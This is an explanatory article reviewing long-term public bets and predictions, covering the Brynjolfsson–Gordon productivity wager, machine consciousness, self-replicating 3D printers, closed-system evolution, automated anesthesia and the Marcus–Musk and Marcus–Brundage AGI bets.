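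The argument has good precedents. Electric power arrived in the early 1880s, but factories took until the 1920s to reorganize around it. American productivity grew only 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995, while businesses were buying computers, and then more than 2.5% a year. The argument's weakness is that slow growth now counts as evidence of fast growth later, so a forecaster can explain away almost any disappointing decade unless he sets a date, as Brynjolfsson did.

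He gave three reasons to expect the upturn in the 2020s: advances in AI and other technologies, a pandemic that sped up changes such as remote work, and loose government spending and monetary policy. Loose policy would keep unemployment low and push up wages, giving companies more reason to save labor.

Gordon thinks recent inventions matter less than earlier ones. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) summarized his view that the growth computers brought before 2004 was a one-time gain, and that nothing since compares with plumbing, mechanization and electricity. In the bet itself, Gordon relied on past productivity growth, which was only 1.1% a year in the 2010s. To win, Brynjolfsson needed productivity to grow more than 60% faster than that.

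Gordon's later research weakens that argument. Gordon and Sayed (2024) attributed much of the slow productivity growth of the 2010s to the aftermath of the 2008 recession. Companies had laid off more workers than the fall in output required, which raised output per hour, and the rehiring that followed slowed its growth. Without this effect, they estimated, growth in the 2010s would have been 1.9% a year, which is above the 1.8% that Gordon bet against, even without any gains from AI.

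### What each side still needs

The bet covers 39 quarters of growth. By the third quarter of 2026, 26 of them had passed and 13 remained, so the bet is exactly two-thirds over. If productivity has grown at an average rate g so far, the rate r at which Brynjolfsson breaks even from here on is given by

1 + r = 1.018³ / (1 + g)²

or roughly r = 5.4% − 2g. Each tenth of a point that he is ahead now lowers the rate he still needs by two-tenths.

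Published reports give a rough minimum for g. Marketplace reported that Brynjolfsson was ahead in March 2025, so the average must have been above 1.8% at that point. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that productivity rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The average since early 2020 is therefore probably still above 1.8%, and 2% is a reasonable guess.

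| Average so far | Brynjolfsson needs more than |
|---|---|
| 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 1.9% | 1.6% |
| 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 2.2% | 1.0% |

At 2%, Gordon wins only if growth averages 1.4% or less until the end of 2029. Growth averaged 1.3% a year from 2006 to 2019, so he needs it to return to about that rate almost immediately and stay there for more than three years. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported faster growth in the latest quarter, at an annual rate of 3.6%, although that adds only about 0.9% to the level of productivity and the bureau revises its figures.

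A recession would not necessarily help Gordon. As his work with Sayed implies, layoffs can raise output per hour at first, and the rehiring that lowers it might come after 2029. On Metaculus, 14 forecasters gave Brynjolfsson a 66% chance of winning. This seems too low, since he is ahead with a third of the time left and his main argument, that AI would advance quickly, has held up well.

### What the economists say now

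Both men spoke to Marketplace in March 2025. Brynjolfsson called the wager "more of a reputational bet" and cited his research on customer service agents, some of whom became as much as 34% more productive with an AI model. Gordon expected AI to raise productivity, but said "It's not going to be a revolution". He doubted AI could automate a large enough share of tasks to make much difference to the whole economy, though he said he would be happy to be surprised. These are Gordon's latest known comments on the bet.

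In early 2026 Brynjolfsson wrote in the Financial Times that revised figures for 2025 suggested the economy was moving from the investment phase to a "harvest phase". McAfee (2026), in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, agreed but noted that Brynjolfsson was not yet claiming victory. McAfee and Brynjolfsson co-founded a company that advises businesses on AI, so McAfee is not a neutral observer. Their colleague Rock also expects Brynjolfsson to win, but attributes the gains so far to the machine learning of the 2010s and thinks generative AI is too new to show up in national figures.

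In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas at first saw no sign of AI in the national statistics. He changed his mind after the upward revision and reported that the economist Jason Furman had also come to agree with Brynjolfsson.

### Why the winner may not be right about AI

If Brynjolfsson wins, AI may still have contributed little. Gordon and Sayed's estimate implies that the old economy could manage 1.9% a year once the effects of a recession had worn off, and one of Brynjolfsson's three reasons was government policy. Output per hour can also rise simply because workers have more equipment, and RAND researchers warn that a temporary surge in investment can raise it without any underlying improvement in innovation. This is a serious problem for interpreting the bet because companies are spending so heavily on AI equipment. The researchers prefer total factor productivity, which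 measures how much more an economy produces from the same combination of labor and capital.

A win for Gordon would be just as hard to interpret. AI might work well but raise productivity too late for the bet's 2029 deadline, as electricity would have if someone had made the same bet in 1890. Some of its benefits might also go uncounted, since official output figures largely leave out free services.

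AI's contribution can't be isolated directly, because nobody can observe how fast productivity would have grown without it. The next best method is to compare industries, since productivity growth should have sped up most in those that use AI most. This comparison may not show much yet. In August, Syverson (2026), who worked with Brynjolfsson on the J-curve, wrote of AI's relationship with productivity that "it is still early".

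## Conscious machines, artificial life and robots

Nova Spivack, an American internet entrepreneur, predicted that no computer or other machine intelligence will be "truly self-aware (ie. will become conscious)" by 2050. It is unclear what argument Spivack gave, or whether anyone has accepted the prediction as a bet. No official statistic will settle it, and a challenger could easily lose even if a machine did become conscious, because there is no agreed way to tell.

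### What a judge would have to decide

Spivack treats self-awareness and consciousness as the same thing, but one can exist without the other. In one ordinary sense, a system is self-aware if it can reason about itself, for example by predicting which questions it will get wrong. Researchers can test for this ability, and some language models already have it to a degree. Consciousness usually means having experiences, such as feeling pain. An animal might feel pain without any concept of itself, and a program might track its own states accurately without feeling anything. The words "truly" and "ie." suggest that Spivack meant experience, which is much harder to test for.

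Scientists have several theories of consciousness, with different implications for computers. According to global workspace theory, people are conscious of information when it becomes available to many specialized processes in the brain at once. Engineers could build software that works like this. Integrated information theory instead ties consciousness to the physical pattern of cause and effect inside a system. Its supporters conclude that an ordinary digital computer has almost no consciousness, whatever program it runs. Two people judging the same machine in 2050 could therefore reach opposite rulings if they accept different theories.

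Experiments on people have not settled which theory of consciousness is right, and they mostly rely on volunteers reporting what they experienced. Such reports are much weaker evidence when they come from a language model. The model has learned from so much human writing about feelings that it could describe them convincingly whether or not it had any. Developers also train models in how to answer questions about their own consciousness, which makes a model's denial that it is conscious as hard to interpret as a claim that it is.

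One way around the problem is to bet on what experts will say. The site Mantic lists play-money prediction markets, including *Will a conscious computer be built before 2050?* The answer is yes if at least ten qualified experts with relevant PhDs sign a formal declaration that computers should be considered conscious. Traders put the chance at 60%. In a related market, *In what year will a conscious computer be built?*, they gave even odds that such a declaration would appear by the end of 2038.

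A judge could apply that rule, but it doesn't test Spivack's claim, because ten enthusiasts could settle the question even if nearly all their colleagues disagreed. The 60% is therefore a poor guide to whether he is right.

If there is still no accepted test in 2050, Long Now will probably find for Spivack, because nobody will have shown that a machine is conscious. A challenger who bet today would also have to make up for 24 years of slower growth in the fund. They would need to be about 84% sure of winning under Kaufman's assumptions about the fund, and even certainty would not be enough under Branwen's, so someone confident that conscious machines are coming could still sensibly refuse the bet.

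### Printers that print printers

Four other predictions concern machines that copy themselves, evolve, or replace skilled people. None had a challenger when Branwen compiled *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* in 2017.

| No. | Predictor | Period | Branwen's estimate in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 345, self-replicating machines | Adrian Bowyer | 2008–2020 | 0% |
| 44, evolution in a closed system | Brig Klyce | 2002–2020 | 0% |
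| 42, artificial life | unclear | 2002–2024 | 50% |
| 43, anesthesia | unclear | 2002–2030 | 30% |

Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, predicted that "self-replicating manufacturing machines will be commonplace by 2020". He was already building one, the RepRap, a 3D printer that lays down melted plastic in layers and can make many of the parts for another RepRap. In *The Self-replicating Rapid Prototyper*, Bowyer (2006) presented the project as an attempt at a universal constructor, the mathematician John von Neumann's idea of a general-purpose manufacturing machine that can also reproduce itself, as a living cell does.

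Bowyer planned to give the designs away so that each owner could print parts for the next machine and the number of printers could grow exponentially. Going from one printer to ten million takes about 23 doublings, so each printer would have had to produce another roughly every six months over the twelve years of the prediction. Printing the parts takes far less time than that. The harder problems were that a RepRap couldn't make all of its own parts, including its motors and electronics, and that a person had to assemble it, so for most people it was easier to buy a finished printer.

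The interviewer at 3DSourced credits Bowyer's project with leading the way to cheap 3D printers, but calls the machines only "partially self-replicating". Bowyer wanted a RepRap in every home, each made by another RepRap, according to The Morning News' *Mr. Bowyer's Fantastic Machine*, and the prediction failed badly by that standard.

The prediction is false on any ordinary reading, because few owners ever used one printer to make another. A lenient judge could still have found some support for it, since it doesn't specify how much of itself a machine must make or how many machines count as commonplace. The Czech company Prusa, whose printers descend from the RepRap, uses many of its own printers to make plastic parts for new ones.

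Branwen offered to bet against Bowyer on May 2, 2017, but there is no sign that Bowyer accepted. Branwen made offers to four predictors that spring, and only one is recorded as interested. That predictor had predicted the fall of Turkey's president, and he and Branwen began negotiating new terms.

### Evolution in a closed system

Klyce predicted that by 2020 nobody would have demonstrated "sustainable evolutionary progress in a genetically closed system", in real or artificial life. Genes cannot enter such a system from outside. Klyce argues for "cosmic ancestry", a theory accepted by very few biologists, which holds that microorganisms from space supplied the genes that evolution on Earth needed.

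In *Testing Darwinism versus Cosmic Ancestry*, Klyce accepts that natural selection can adjust existing genes and switch them on and off, but denies that it can produce wholly new genetic programs. If it can, he argues, a closed experiment should eventually show it happening. Biologists may reply that the experiments are too short, since life on Earth has had billions of years. Klyce answers that a computer model can run a generation in a fraction of a second, and that no model has produced unmistakable progress either. But the models may have failed because their simulated worlds are too simple, with little for evolution to discover however fast they run.

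The best candidate for a demonstration came from Richard Lenski's laboratory at Michigan State University, which has bred *E. coli* bacteria for tens of thousands of generations. In 2008 the laboratory reported that one population had evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, which *E. coli* normally can't do. Markey (2008) called Klyce's dismissal of the result "unfair" in *Didn't Lenski just demonstrate this?*, on an online forum that Klyce had set up. Klyce held that a single new ability is not open-ended progress.

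Later work showed that the bacteria had duplicated an existing gene and placed the copy under a different genetic switch. Whether this counts as a new program depends on the definition, and Klyce never had a good one. Before he made the prediction, he wrote in *Is Sustained Macroevolutionary Progress Possible?* (2000) that somebody would first have to find a way to measure and verify such progress. In a 2007 email he admitted that the terms and definitions in a challenge he had suggested "were not good enough". He also offered $20,000 for just the design of a demonstration.

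On January 1, 2020, he nevertheless declared the prediction "upheld". Branwen had given the same statement a 0% chance of being true. Branwen may have thought that biologists had already demonstrated such progress, or he may have missed the "not" in a long sentence. Nobody could have settled the disagreement from the wording. The word "sustainable" makes it even harder to settle, because an experiment that ends can't prove that the progress would have continued.

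### A Latin name for artificial life

No. 42 is stranger but easier to judge. It predicted that by 2024 "biologists and others" would give a Latin taxonomic name to "artificial" life "emerging somewhere out of the soup of human technology" and declare it "viable for study". There is still no agreed definition of life, but a judge would not need one, because biologists have formal rules for naming species and the judge could look for the name.

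The prediction was about life that emerges from technology, perhaps from computer programs that copy themselves. No such life has a recognized Latin name, so the prediction seems to be false. The nearest case is probably a bacterium with a synthetic genome that Craig Venter's institute created in 2010. People sometimes call it *Mycoplasma laboratorium*, which resembles a species name, but Venter's team built it deliberately, using a genome copied largely from a natural bacterium.

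### Anesthesia without anesthetists

The clearest of the four is no. 43, the prediction that "all surgical anesthesia will be administered and monitored by computers" by 2030, with "no need for professional medical supervision beyond the surgeon". The word "all" makes this easy to disprove, because the prediction is false if even one hospital still has an anesthetist looking after a patient during an operation.

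Some of the technology exists, such as pumps that adjust the dose of an anesthetic automatically. *Recent advances in the technology of anesthesia* (Seger and Cannesson, 2020) credited better monitoring and delivery equipment with making anesthesia safer and more efficient. But automation has sold poorly even for simpler procedures. Johnson & Johnson gave up on Sedasys, a machine that sedated patients for routine colonoscopies, in 2016 because too few hospitals bought it.

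Specialists now mostly discuss AI as an aid to the people in the operating room rather than a replacement for them. *The Future of Anesthesia*, a 2025 article from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, recommends it as a "complement to the human connection" that can help with complex decisions. The article's main example is a 75-year-old man whose blood pressure fell repeatedly during cancer surgery and who became delirious afterward. The hope is that software could predict such risks early enough for staff to act.

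Branwen's 30% estimate was too high even in 2017, because a single exception is enough to prove the prediction wrong. The deadline is still more than two years away, so the rules would allow someone to challenge the prediction now. On Branwen's assumptions, a four-year bet beats an index fund if the challenger is more than about 58% sure of winning. A challenger could reasonably be 99% sure, so the predictor would be foolish to accept.

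### What happens to a prediction nobody challenges

A challenger would have helped with the vaguer entries by asking what they meant. In 2002, Baer and colleagues wrote that one of the foundation's responsibilities was to help bettors find "sufficiently clear wording" for their terms. Kurzweil and Kapor, for instance, agreed that the computer in their Turing test could contain no biological neurons and that the human it competes with could have no neural implants. A prediction without a challenger can stay on the register for decades without anyone clarifying its terms.

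Branwen sent Long Now a list of predictions he thought it should remove, many because nobody could judge them. One was that people will stop thinking of time as a line and see it as a "polarity between content and context". Long Now replied that it would keep the list in mind if it ever updated the site.

Long Now sometimes assesses unchallenged predictions, but loosely. Long Now Foundation's *12 long bets and predictions about 02020* (2020) reviewed a selection of bets and predictions that had reached their final year, but left out Bowyer's and Klyce's. One predictor had expected over-the-counter tickets for space travel, "at the least to Moon". The verdict was "Yes and no", because Virgin Galactic had sold seats for $250,000. The answer should have been no, because those seats were for short trips to the edge of space.

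Another predictor expected 75% of new electricity generation in the United States to come from renewable sources. Long Now marked this as true based on a January forecast that wind and solar would make up 76% of new *capacity* that year. Capacity is what a plant can produce at full power, and wind and solar plants produce much less than that on average. Both assessments are fine for a blog post, but a bettor with money at stake would have objected to them.

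### The bet Elon Musk did not take

If the register has gained an entry on language models or robots since 2017, it has attracted little notice. It nearly got a large one in 2022, after Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as flexible and capable as a person, by 2029. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, proposed five tasks that he thought AI would not be able to do in 2029:

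- watch a movie and explain accurately what is going on, including the characters' motives
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

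Musk would win if AI could do at least three of the tasks. Marcus added in 2024 that a single system had to do them, since three separate programs would not be general.

Long Now offered to host the bet. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk weighed in on artificial general intelligence* (2022) quoted Kevin Kelly promising Marcus whatever help he needed to place it on Long Bets. Others added money to Marcus's stake, beginning with the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa. According to Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong about*, these pledges brought the pool to half a million dollars, and Kelly wanted to show the bet beside the one between Kurzweil and Kapor. Musk never replied. If he had matched the pool, the total would have equaled the $1 million prize in Buffett's bet.

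Musk might well have won. Three tasks would have been enough, so he would not have needed a robot that could cook. AI systems can now discuss novels in detail, write programs much longer than 10,000 lines and convert difficult proofs into checkable code. Marcus could still have insisted on the words "reliably" and "bug-free", though very few human programmers could write 10,000 lines without a bug either.

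Musk also ignored a later offer with a much earlier deadline. He had guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. In *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, Marcus described offering to bet him $1 million that it would not be. Another person raised the offer to $10 million. Marcus admitted that he wouldn't have taken the bet in Musk's place, because Musk's claim was so strong.

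Marcus eventually found an opponent in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms they agreed on. Brundage wins if a panel of judges decides that AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if he loses, and Brundage will give $20,000 if he does. Brundage's side is worth taking only for someone more than 91% sure of winning, which suggests how confident he is. Long Bets would have had to turn the bet down because the odds are not even.
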